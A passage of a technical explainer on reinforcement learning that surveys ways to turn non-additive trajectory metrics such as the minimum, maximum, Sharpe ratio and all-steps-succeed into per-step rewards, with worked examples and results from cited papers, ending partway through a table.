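# Learning per-step rewards that approximate a non-additive trajectory metric

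## Trajectories, returns and metrics that are not sums

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system to make decisions in sequence: the system acts, something scores the result, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The system is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each time step the agent observes the *state*, a description of its situation, and picks an *action*, after which the environment moves to a new state. The *policy*, written π, is the rule for picking: it assigns a probability to each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in it, τ = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …), is a *trajectory*. In the standard set-up every step also brings a number, the reward r(s,a). The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, and training looks for the policy with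 the highest expected return. (Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ. Returns here are undiscounted unless the text says otherwise.)

*Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy's (2024) survey of the field, illustrates these ideas with a corridor of three cells and an exit at either end. The agent moves up or down, and receives a reward of 1 for leaving by the bottom exit and 0 for every other move. If the policy chooses each direction with equal probability, the expected return is 1/4 from the top cell, 1/2 from the middle and 3/4 from the bottom. These values form the policy's *value function*, V(s), which gives the expected return from each state s. A *critic* is a learned estimate of such values, usually a neural network trained alongside the policy. With a good critic, the agent can judge a move without waiting for the episode to end. A step down from the middle cell raises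 the expected return from 1/2 to 3/4, so that step gets a credit of 1/4, called its advantage.

### Additive and non-additive metrics

The corridor came with its reward. In practice people often start from the other end, with a score for the whole run and no idea what any single step was worth. Write R(τ) for that score. The metric is *additive* if some function r satisfies

R(τ) = r(s_0,a_0) + r(s_1,a_1) + … + r(s_{T−1},a_{T−1})

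for every trajectory the environment can produce, and *non-additive* if no such function exists. The definition depends on what the state contains, and adding memory to the state can sometimes turn a non-additive metric into an exact sum, as the next section explains.

A two-step episode is often enough to show that a metric is not additive. Each step can go well or badly, and the second state contains no information about how the first step went. If the metric R is additive, then R(good, good) + R(bad, bad) must equal R(good, bad) + R(bad, good), because both sides add up the same four rewards. But if a good step scores 1, a bad step scores 0, and the metric is the score of the worst step, the left side is 1 + 0 and the right side is 0 + 0. No per-step reward can therefore sum to this metric, however flexible the network that produces it.

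The worst-step score, min(r_0, …, r_{T−1}), is the right metric for weakest-link problems. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of network routing, where the narrowest link determines how good a path is. The all-steps-succeed metric is not a sum either. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) writes it as a product of zeros and ones, whose expected value is the probability that every step succeeds. The Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of an investment strategy, divides the mean of the gains by their standard deviation, so the contribution of one day's gain depends on every other day's.

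With a non-additive metric, the best action can depend on rewards the agent has already received, which never happens with a sum. Nägele and colleagues show this with a two-step problem. The first step offers no choice and pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. At the second step the agent can gamble, which pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1, or play safe, which is assumed here to pay 0. To maximise the expected sum it should always gamble, because the gamble pays 0.7 on average. To maximise the expected minimum it should gamble after a 1 (0.7 against 0) but play safe after a −1 (−1 against −1.1), because the minimum is already −1 and the gamble can only lower it.

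### Averaging after scoring, and scoring after averaging

Policies and most environments are random, so a metric's definition must specify how it handles many episodes. The two ways to do this are easy to confuse because both involve a nonlinear function and an average.

In the first form, each episode gets its own score and the metric is the mean of those scores, E[f(τ)], where f is the trajectory-level metric R. The worst-step score and the all-steps-succeed metric usually take this form. The second form, ρ(E[ν(τ)]), averages a list of measurements ν(τ) across episodes, then combines the averages into one number with a generally nonlinear function ρ. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Weng and Tan, 2023) builds its method on the second form, which includes the first as the special case where ρ is the identity function.

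Cost per action in online advertising shows the difference. Suppose one episode spends 10 and brings in one purchase, and another spends 10 and brings in ten. The mean of the two ratios is 5.5, while the ratio of the two means is 20/11, or about 1.8, which is the figure that matters to an advertiser who pays the total bill.

The order of operations can also reverse a ranking. Qian and colleagues test their method on a simulated data-centre network with the metric log(throughput) − δ log(delay). Throughput is the number of bytes that all hosts receive divided by the delivery time, delay is the average time a packet spends in transit, and δ, which they set to 1, controls how much delay matters. With delay fixed, an erratic controller might have a throughput of 1 in half its episodes and 100 in the other half, while a steady one always achieves 20. Averaging the base-10 logarithm of each episode's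 throughput gives the erratic controller 1.0 and the steady one 1.3. Averaging throughput first and then taking the logarithm gives them 1.7 and 1.3, which reverses the ranking.

The Sharpe ratio can take either form. Nägele and colleagues compute it from the successive gains inside one episode, which makes it a score f(τ). If it is instead computed from the mean and standard deviation of total gain across episodes, it needs the second form, with ν(τ) = (x, x²) and ρ(m, q) = m/√(q − m²), where x is an episode's total gain.

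In standard reinforcement learning, scoring each episode and then averaging gives the same result as averaging the episodes and then scoring, because the objective is linear. The two usually differ when the objective is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the score of the average is then at most the average of the scores. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) studies this difference for objectives that depend on how often a policy visits each state. It bounds the loss from optimising the score of the average when performance will depend on n episodes. The bound shrinks only as 1/√n, so it is loosest for a policy that runs once. The paper's example is a trading strategy, where the investor lives through one realisation and has little use for a criterion that first averages over imaginary ones. It seems right, then, to average the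 scores if each episode matters to somebody by itself, and to score the average if only the pooled total matters.

Under the second form, a single episode has no score of its own to use as a label. A method like that of Qian and colleagues therefore has to fit its rewards to batches of episodes.

### Handing over the score at the end

An obvious plan is to give the agent no reward until the episode is over and then give it R(τ). This works, in the sense that it optimises the right thing. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimisation, goes through the derivation for ordinary returns, and nothing in it needs the return to be a sum. Let φ be the policy's parameters. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the starting probability, the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's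 terms depend on φ. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

∇E[R(τ)] = E[ R(τ) · Σ_t ∇log π_φ(a_t|s_t) ].

Run the policy n times, average, and the result is the REINFORCE estimator, which *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits to Williams in 1992:

ĝ = (1/n) Σ_i R(τ_i) Σ_t ∇log π_φ(a_t^i|s_t^i).

R does not have to be differentiable, so it can be a minimum, a ratio or a pass/fail verdict. For metrics of the form ρ(E[ν(τ)]), applying the chain rule once gives each trajectory a weight equal to its measurements ν(τ) multiplied by the slopes of ρ at the current averages E[ν(τ)]. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends policy gradients to scores of whole sets of trajectories, which cannot be expressed as scores of single trajectories.

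The estimator is noisy because it multiplies the gradient of every action in the episode by the same number, R(τ), whether or not that action mattered. Consider an episode of 100 independent steps, each of which goes right with probability 1/2. The metric is the number of steps that go right, which is additive, but the agent sees only the total. The total has a variance of 25, and each step contributes 0.25, or 1%, so 99% of the variance in the weight on any action comes from the other 99 steps.

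The size of this problem depends roughly on the mean square of the weight. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) derives the variance of the estimate as the mean squared length of ∇log π times the variance of the return around a baseline, a reference value that the algorithm subtracts from the return. The derivation treats the two factors as independent given the state. Taken literally, that assumption would make the expected gradient zero, so the formula is only good for magnitudes. In the 100-step example, the mean square of the raw score is 2,525. Subtracting the average score, 50, reduces it to 25. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that this kind of baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If the agent could see each step's own result, it could weight the step by that result alone, minus its average of 1/2, and the mean square would drop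 to 0.25.

Another standard fix, which OpenAI's tutorial calls reward-to-go, weights each action only by the rewards that come after it, since an action cannot affect the past. If the only reward is a single score at the end, this changes nothing, because the score comes after every action.

End-of-episode scores can still be useful, as language models show. Each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action for such a model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) attributes the high variance of REINFORCE on language models to giving every token the same return. GRPO, a popular method that compares several answers to the same prompt, also gives every token in an answer the same credit. Yet reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned from outcome-level rewards. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, calls uniform credit a crude approximation that works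 for shorter trajectories, and argues that the problem grows as trajectories become longer and more complex.

Training directly on the metric has worked less well on small control problems. Qian and colleagues ran a REINFORCE-like algorithm on the metric of a simulated driving competition, and it did poorly compared with their learned rewards. This comparison is slightly weaker evidence because the algorithm was a baseline in a paper proposing a different method.

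Ren and Xie measure how much more data an agent needs when each trajectory carries only one label instead of a reward at every step. They study offline learning, where the agent has a fixed set of recorded trajectories and cannot gather more. When the target is an ordinary sum over H steps, learning a policy within ε of the best from single labels takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories. With a reward at every step, the known lower bound is of order H³/ε². Their hard case has deterministic transitions and only two actions, so the extra factor of H comes entirely from combining H rewards into one label.

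The all-steps-succeed metric requires far more trajectories. In the worst case, getting the expected shortfall below 1/8 takes more than 2^(H−2) trajectories, which is over 260,000 for H = 20 steps. Almost every recorded trajectory contains a failure, and the final score of zero doesn't show where it occurred.

### What a per-step reward buys

These bounds hold for any learner that is given only the final labels, including one that first fits a per-step reward to them. A *surrogate reward* r_θ(s,a) learned from those labels therefore adds no information about the metric, but it helps the training algorithm use the information it has. Ren and Xie's algorithm, which matches the H⁴ rate, fits such a reward.

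The main benefit of per-step rewards is a usable critic, which can learn from one transition at a time by moving its estimate V(s_t) towards r_θ(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}). This target includes the randomness of only one step, while the full return includes that of all remaining steps, but the target also includes any error in V(s_{t+1}). A critic can be trained on end scores too, but for a non-additive metric the current state may not contain enough information to predict them. For example, if an early step has failed, the all-steps-succeed metric is certain to be 0, but a critic can't predict this from the current state if that state doesn't record the failure.

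A learned reward also gives the agent feedback sooner. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, mention molecular design, where a chemist can measure the target property only after the whole sequence of modifications is complete. With a learned reward, the agent gets useful feedback after each modification, even in sequences the network has never seen finished, if the network has generalised well.

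A surrogate reward also makes it possible to learn from old data. Basic REINFORCE needs trajectories from the current policy, so it can't reuse a batch after updating the policy. Many critic-based algorithms instead learn from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (s, a, r, s′), long after the policy that generated them has changed. The surrogate can supply r even for episodes that nobody scored, and can recompute it whenever the surrogate network improves.

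Two related lines of work also learn rewards instead of specifying them by hand. A *reward model* is a network trained to predict human or automatic judgements of behaviour, and its outputs serve as the reward. Ren and Xie analyse a version in which the judge chooses between two trajectories and the model learns per-step rewards whose sums predict that choice.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from examples of behaviour and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour sensible. Qian and colleagues point out that most such work assumes access to demonstrations, often from near-experts, which many applications do not have.

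Learning a per-step reward assumes that the episode's score is approximately a sum, as Ren, Guo and colleagues state openly. This is plausible for the metrics they have in mind, such as distance run or products made, but false for the metrics in this section. The two-step gamble illustrates the resulting loss. If the second state keeps no record of the first payoff, an agent trained on any reward r_θ(s,a) cannot tell the two situations apart. The best it can do is gamble every time, for an expected minimum of −0.2, when −0.15 was available. The loss is small in this toy problem, but the example does not show how much a policy would lose with long episodes, learned networks and an optimiser that pushes hard on whatever reward it has.

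## Metrics that can be rewritten exactly as a sum of rewards

Any trajectory score can be written as a sum of per-step rewards if the reward can depend on the whole history. For example, the reward can be zero until the last step and then equal R(τ), as in the end-of-episode scheme from the previous section. Whether a metric is additive therefore depends on what information the reward function takes as input. Many metrics can't be written as a sum of rewards that depend only on the current state and action, but a surprising number of them become exact sums if the reward can also depend on a short summary of the past.

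*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) describes a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and is still waiting. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, this reward depends on the past. An agent that ignores this dependence may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how large the penalty is for making it. Adding one variable to the state, recording whether an order is outstanding, removes the dependence. A reward that depends only on the current state and action is *Markovian*, and adding variables to the state to make it so is *state augmentation*.

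### Telescoping the metric

Nägele and colleagues turn this idea into a general recipe. They assume that every step produces a number x_t, such as a speed or a day's gain, and that the metric is some function f of the list of these numbers. The reward for a step is the change it makes to the score so far:

r_t = f(x_0, …, x_t) − f(x_0, …, x_{t−1}),

where the score of an empty list counts as 0. In the sum of these rewards, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the final score remains. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.

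Computing r_t requires some information about the earlier numbers. The recipe stores this information in a memory h_t and adds it to the agent's state, which becomes the pair (s_t, h_t). A fixed rule updates the memory after each step, and the reward depends only on h_t and x_t.

For the maximum, the memory h_t is the largest number so far and the reward is max(0, x_t − h_t), so the agent gets a positive reward only when it sets a new maximum. For the minimum, h_t is the smallest number so far and the reward is min(0, x_t − h_t), which penalizes each new minimum. In both cases, the reward at the first step is x_0.

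Computing the Sharpe ratio step by step requires the running mean of the gains, m, the running mean of their squares, q, and a step count to update both means. The ratio so far is m/√(q − m²), and each step's reward is the change in this ratio. After a single gain, the standard deviation is zero and the ratio is undefined. The table below uses 0 there, which does not affect the total because intermediate scores cancel.

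| Step | x_t | Max so far | Reward | Min so far | Reward | Sharpe so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.84 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.86 | 0.02 |
| Sum | | | 5 | | 1 | | 1.86 |

The Sharpe rewards add up to the right total, but that doesn't make each one a sensible measure of what its step contributed. The gain of 5 is the largest of the four, yet its reward is −0.16 because it raises the volatility by 63% and the mean by only 50%. The smallest gain, 1, has a reward of 2.00, mainly because the ratio first becomes defined at that step.

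For the all-steps-succeed metric, the memory is a single bit that records whether any step has failed yet. The reward is −1 at the first failure and 0 at every other step, so the metric equals 1 plus the sum of the rewards. The previous section's exponential lower bound for learning this metric from final labels doesn't apply here, because the telescoped reward marks the first failed step.

Since intermediate scores cancel, a designer can choose convenient ones. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) does this for constrained problems, in which the agent must also respect limits on some running cost. An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent breaks the constraint. The 2026 method instead tracks the constraint in an augmented state and uses the change in a penalty function of the tracked quantity. These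 changes telescope when summed, and each one is bounded.

### Why the policy also needs the memory

Both the reward and the policy must depend on h_t, as the two-step gamble from the previous section shows. The first payoff is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then either takes a safe payoff of 0 (which the action values in the paper by Nägele and colleagues confirm) or gambles on a payoff of 1 with a 10% risk of −2.

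The memory at the second step is the first payoff, and the second reward is min(0, x_1 − h_1). After a first payoff of 1, playing safe lowers the minimum from 1 to 0, for a reward of −1. Gambling usually costs nothing and lowers the minimum by 3 one time in ten, for an expected reward of −0.3. After a first payoff of −1, playing safe costs nothing and gambling costs 0.1 on average. Gambling only after a 1 is therefore best, as before, and the expected total is

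0.5 × (1 − 0.3) + 0.5 × (−1 + 0) = −0.15.

If the policy loses access to the memory but the rewards are unchanged, the agent always gambles and gets −0.2, as in the previous section, even though the rewards still sum to the exact minimum in every episode. The loss of 0.05 comes entirely from the policy's lack of memory.

Nägele and colleagues also test an earlier method by Cui and Yu on this problem. It changes how the agent computes values but not the state, and it always plays safe, which gives −0.5. Most of that gap may come from the calculation's starting value rather than from a lack of memory. The published values fit a calculation that sets the value after the last step to 0, so a winning gamble counts as min(1, 0) = 0. If that value were plus infinity, which leaves a minimum unchanged, the method would always gamble and get −0.2.

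When the policy receives the memory, the expected sum of the telescoped rewards equals the expected metric for every policy. Nägele and colleagues prove this for both random and deterministic environments. Standard algorithms therefore work unmodified and keep their convergence guarantees. In *To the Max*, Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) also augment the state to handle random environments, but only for the maximum. They keep the original rewards, so they have to change the learning algorithm.

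### Experiments with telescoped rewards

The first test by Nägele and colleagues uses Lunar Lander, in which an agent must land a simulated spacecraft in random wind. They subtract c times the highest speed during the episode from the usual return, where c is a constant. The comparison agent gets a penalty of c times the squared speed at every step, an additive approximation that an engineer might write by hand. They trained five agents for each of several values of c. The agents with the exact penalty consistently achieved a better trade-off between return and top speed. This is good evidence that the squared-speed penalty is a poor substitute for a maximum, though other additive penalties might have come closer.

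The portfolio experiment is less encouraging. An agent divides its money each day among 11 sector indices of the S&P 500, using data from 2006 to 2021. Agents train on five years of data, the best one is selected on the next year, and it is tested on the year after that. The window then moves forward a year, for ten periods in all. The baseline trains on the differential Sharpe ratio, an approximate per-step reward from the 1990s.

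| | Approximate Sharpe reward | Exact Sharpe reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | 10.51 ± 1.65 | 13.33 ± 1.14 |
| Evaluation year | 1.43 ± 0.18 | 1.35 ± 0.15 |
| Test year | 0.53 ± 0.26 | 0.51 ± 0.09 |

The exact reward made the agent better at maximising the Sharpe ratio of the years it trained on, and none of this carried over to later years. Both agents lost about 95% of their training score on the test. Nägele and colleagues put this down to overfitting and expect the exact reward to win once realistic market simulators can supply more data. That may be right, but they didn't test it. (The baseline also had a small advantage, since the training settings came from earlier work that had tuned them for it.)

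They had more success with search problems, where the agent modifies an object step by step and only the best version it finds matters. The metric is the drop in cost from the start to the lowest point of the episode. The telescoped reward is nonzero only when the agent reaches a new lowest cost, so the agent can pass through worse versions without a penalty. When the task was to simplify ZX-diagrams, which are graphs that represent quantum processes, an agent trained on the ordinary sum of cost changes needed about twice as many steps to reach the best performance. On five tasks in preparing quantum states, the average cost improvement over the course of training was 3% to 62% higher with the telescoped reward. On five related tasks in finding error-correcting codes, it made almost no difference.

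Learning was slow at first when episodes lasted many hundreds of steps. Nägele and colleagues suggest that an untrained agent mostly raises the cost, so it rarely reaches a new lowest cost and gets zero reward at almost every step. Rewards that sum exactly to the metric can therefore be nearly as sparse as a single score at the end of the episode.

### Changing the Bellman equation instead

The *Bellman equation* defines the value of a state as the next reward plus the value of the state that follows. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rewards and the state unchanged but replaces the addition with another operation. To compute the maximum, the value of a state becomes the larger of the next reward and the value of the state that follows, starting from minus infinity at the end of the episode. For rewards of 3, 1, 5 and 2, working backwards gives values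 of 2, 5, 5 and 5.

Some metrics need more than one number. For the mean, the critic predicts the sum and the count of the remaining rewards and divides one by the other. For the Sharpe ratio it can predict the count, the sum and the sum of squares. These are much the same quantities that Nägele and colleagues store in h_t, but here they describe the future, and the agent has to predict them. In the telescoping method they describe the past, and the agent only has to record them. (Language-model training also has a version of this idea, in which a step's credit is the minimum of later scores; the section on over-optimisation returns to it.)

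Leaving the state unchanged can limit how well a policy does. In the two-step gamble, a policy without memory can do no better than −0.2, whatever equation its critic uses. The problem can arise even when nothing is random. Suppose the metric is the mean, the first step gives a reward of 10, and the agent then chooses between one more step with a reward of 3 and two more steps with a reward of 4 each. The single step gives the higher mean over the whole episode (6.5 against 6), but the two steps give the higher mean over the remaining rewards (4 against 3). Tang and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that is best from every state, so this problem has no optimal policy under the mean. Adding the memory (10, 1 step) to the state removes the conflict.

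Random environments add another difficulty. If the current reward is 0 and the next is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the expected maximum is 0.5, but the maximum of the expected rewards is 0. To compute the expected maximum, the critic must predict a whole distribution instead of an average. Tang and colleagues give the equation for this but leave a full study of its behaviour to future work.

They tested their method on the same portfolio environment. Over five random seeds, it reached a Sharpe ratio of 1.12 ± 0.92 in the test period, against 0.48 ± 0.79 for the telescoped rewards and 0.29 ± 1.22 for the approximate ones. If the spreads are ordinary standard deviations across seeds, the lead over telescoping is about 1.2 standard errors, too little to say that one method is better.

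Another of their experiments shows why the metric needs to be chosen carefully. They trained a lander to maximise the sum of its rewards minus their variance, and it stayed in the air until the mission ended. Landing produces one very large positive reward and crashing produces one very large negative reward, so the variance penalty discourages both.

Telescoping seems better for most purposes. It works with unmodified software, since it only adds a layer between the environment and the learning algorithm, and its guarantee covers stochastic environments. Changing the Bellman equation makes more sense when the state has to stay small and the environment is close to deterministic, but it produces no per-step rewards on which to train a surrogate r_θ.

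### Where exact rewriting stops

Both methods need the per-step numbers x_t. If a chemist measures only the finished molecule, the half-finished one has no score to subtract. RUDDER, covered in a later section, instead uses a network to predict the final score at each step and takes the differences between successive predictions as rewards.

The memory also has to stay small. Storing all past numbers always works, but the state then grows with every step. Nägele and colleagues show that k + 1 numbers are enough whenever the metric is a function of the episode's length and a fixed number k of running quantities, such as sums, products or minima. The median doesn't fit this pattern, because any past number might turn out to be the middle one. Tang and colleagues exclude it from their method for the same reason, along with the semivariance, and mention running estimates of quantiles as a possible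 approximation.

Even a memory of fixed size can require a lot of computation. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, describe a robot taxi with three time slots left before it must recharge. It can serve three rides in neighbourhood A, or two in B, or one in each. One ride in each never scores highest under a weighted sum of the two counts, but it does under a metric that rewards balance, such as the geometric mean of the counts. To follow that plan, the taxi has to pick up a passenger the first time it is in A and drive away the second time, so it must remember the rides it has given.

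Their algorithm stores the accumulated reward for each objective, rounded down to a grid of width α. With T steps, d objectives and rewards between 0 and 1, the grid has about (T/α)^d points. For 100 steps, a width of 0.1 and three objectives, this gives a billion points for every state. The guarantee requires a smooth metric, since otherwise a small rounding error could change the score a lot.

When nobody knows what the memory should contain, Gaon and Brafman have the agent learn it. The agent records which histories earned a reward and which didn't, and fits a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, that tells the two apart. The automaton's current state then becomes part of the agent's state. Gaon and Brafman prove that one version of this method converges to an optimal policy in the limit, provided some finite automaton can recognise the rewarded histories.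 They note that finding the right automaton from an arbitrary set of examples is computationally hard.

Tasks without a time limit raise another problem. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies goals written in a formal logic of time, such as "eventually reach the target". One bit of memory is enough to record whether the agent has reached the target. Yet the paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after a finite number of interactions unless some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has met the goal. In its example, one action leads to the target with probability p per attempt, and the other leads to a dead end with the same probability. If p is 0.001, an agent has less than a 10% chance of learning which action is which in 100 attempts, and p could be even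 smaller. Fixed-length episodes avoid this problem.

Finally, telescoping works inside one episode, so it can't handle metrics of the form ρ(E[ν(τ)]), which combine averages over many episodes. More memory wouldn't help. Suppose one trajectory yields the measurements (1, 0), another yields (0, 1), and the metric is the smaller of the two averages. A policy that produces each trajectory with probability 1/2 scores 0.5, and a policy that always produces the same one scores 0. But under any per-step reward, the mixed policy's expected return is the average of the two trajectories' returns, so it can't exceed both. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several expected returns only if some weighted sum of those returns gives the same ranking.

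*Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) works around this for the long-run Sharpe ratio by replacing it with a combination of the squared mean and the variance, weighted by a parameter. The method solves that problem, uses the solution's Sharpe ratio to update the parameter, and repeats. The ratio rises at each round and converges to the best achievable value. The agent therefore optimizes a series of objectives instead of one fixed reward.

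### What a reward on the given states can express

If the state has to stay as it is, some environments have tasks that no Markovian reward can capture. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this for each of three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories.

Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the task is to use a different action in each state. The two acceptable policies are to take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, or the reverse. If a reward makes both policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so every combination is optimal, including the two policies that use the same action in both states. Much as in the swapping test in the previous section, this happens because a per-step reward can't make one choice better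 or worse depending on another choice that the state doesn't record.

A more natural example is a grid in which the agent should always move in the same direction, whichever of the four it is. No reward that depends only on the agent's position can make the four policies that do this better than all others. Adding the previous move to the state solves the problem, because the reward can then penalise every change of direction.

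Some tasks can be expressed with a reward only if acceptable policies are allowed to differ in value. Suppose a policy in the two-state example is acceptable if it uses action 1 in at least one state. No reward makes the three acceptable policies equally good and the fourth worse. However, a reward that is higher for action 1 in both states ranks all three above the fourth, with the policy that uses action 1 in both states at the top.

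Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. In a known environment, a policy's expected return is a linear function of the rewards, so the task becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. They ran the algorithm on random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward, so the failures are not confined to contrived examples. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

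Skalse and Abate ask when a reward can express a transformed version of another return, such as its logarithm, which would make the agent risk-averse. They prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two rewards on the same states rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. This rules out logarithms, exponentials and the other usual ways of modelling risk aversion.

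The proof considers every sequence of states and actions, including ones the environment could never produce. Skalse and Abate point out that the result can fail if only the possible sequences are considered. In a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached by only one path, a reward given at the end of the path can express any transformation. This works for the same reason as state augmentation, because each state in the tree contains its whole history.

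Their results concern the ranking of all policies, which is much harder to reproduce than the best policy alone. Any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward, such as one that gives 1 whenever the agent takes the action that policy would choose. Skalse and Abate argue that making the right policy optimal is not enough, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. Most reward-learning algorithms fit a Markovian reward whether or not the task has one. Skalse and Abate leave open how much worse the resulting policy can be.

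## The best additive approximation of a non-additive metric

The exact methods need a number at every step and a memory small enough to add to the state. Without these, a per-step reward can only approximate a non-additive metric. The usual measure of how well it does so is the mean squared error over some distribution of trajectories, typically the ones the agent has already produced:

L(θ) = E[(R(τ) − Σ_t r_θ(s_t,a_t))²].

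We assume for now that data is unlimited and that the network can represent any function of the step number, the state and the action. Any remaining error then comes from the metric itself, and training cannot remove it.

### The closest sum

Let G be the sum of per-step rewards with the lowest loss. If its error, R − G, were correlated with some function of a single step, h(s_t,a_t), then adding a small multiple of h to that step's reward would lower the loss. So the error must be uncorrelated with every function of a single step. This makes G the orthogonal projection of the metric R onto the space of all such sums.

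If h is 1 for one state and action at one step and 0 everywhere else, then G and R must have the same average over the trajectories that contain that state and action at that step. The best sum's error therefore averages to zero given the state and action at any single step, and the errors that remain depend on combinations of steps.

If the steps are independent of each other in the data, there is an explicit formula:

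G(τ) = E[R] + Σ_t (E[R | s_t,a_t] − E[R]).

Each term in the sum is a *main effect*, which is how far the metric's average, given what happens at step t, is above or below its overall average. The best sum leaves out the rest of the metric, which is the interaction residual. The best sum and the residual are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the metric, and Var(G)/Var(R) is the share that the best sum explains.

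*Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (Wang, Ren et al., 2020) derives the same formula for n agents that act simultaneously and share one score. Each agent's term is the average score given its own action, minus (n−1)/n of the overall average. The algebra is the same with steps in place of agents. The proof assumes that the agents choose independently and that the data covers every combination of actions. In most episodes, an early action influences later states, so the steps are not independent. The projection still exists, but finding it requires a regression.

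### When every step has to succeed

Take two steps, each of which succeeds (a = 1) with probability p and fails (a = 0) otherwise. The metric is R = a_1·a_2, so both steps have to succeed. Its overall average is p². After a success at the first step the average is p, and after a failure it is 0, so the main effect of the first step is p(a_1 − p). The second step works the same way, and the best sum is

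G = p² + p(a_1 − p) + p(a_2 − p) = p(a_1 + a_2) − p².

The reward for succeeding at one step is p, the probability that the other step succeeds. The constant −p² can go into either step's reward.

The residual is (a_1 − p)(a_2 − p), with variance p²(1 − p)². The metric's variance is p²(1 − p²), so the best additive approximation explains a fraction 2p/(1 + p) of that variance.

| Trajectory | R | Best sum, p = 0.1 | Best sum, p = 0.5 | Best sum, p = 0.9 |
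|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two failures | 0 | −0.01 | −0.25 | −0.81 |
| One success | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Two successes | 1 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Variance explained | | 18% | 67% | 95% |

The three columns use the same metric and differ only in the policy that produced the data. The best per-step reward for a non-additive metric therefore depends on the distribution of trajectories. When p = 0.9, the fit is good even though it predicts −0.81 for two failures, because two failures happen in only 1% of episodes.

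For H steps, the reward for a success is p^(H−1) and the share explained is H·p^(H−1)·(1 − p)/(1 − p^H). At p = 0.5 the share simplifies to H/(2^H − 1), which is about 1% for ten steps, and the best sum predicts 0.011 for a perfect trajectory whose true score is 1. If each of the ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, the share is 59%, and at 99% it is 96%. An additive reward therefore describes this metric well once the agent is already good at the task, but very poorly at the start of training, when the agent most needs guidance.

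A poor fit doesn't always lead to a bad policy, though. Even at 1%, every success has a positive reward, so the sum is highest when all ten steps succeed. More generally, *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (Hammer and Holzman, 1992) proves that if switching a yes/no input from 0 to 1 never lowers a function, that input's coefficient in the best linear approximation is never negative. This result assumes that every combination of inputs is equally likely. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) extends the analysis to independent inputs with any probabilities. The coefficient is the average change in the function when that input switches from 0 to 1, so it is again never negative.

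The guarantee is useful only if the agent can succeed at every step. Suppose it has to choose between two policies for a ten-step task. The first always succeeds at nine steps. The second succeeds at all ten in half of its episodes and at none in the other half. The fitted reward is the same for a success at any step, so it favours the first policy, which averages nine successes against five, even though only the second ever completes the task.

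### When the best sum picks the wrong actions

With other metrics, the best additive approximation can rank the wrong trajectory highest even when the right one is available. In the following game, the agent makes two choices, and the second state does not record the first choice.

| First action | Second action | R | Best sum, uniform data | Best sum, second action is 0 in 90% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
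| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

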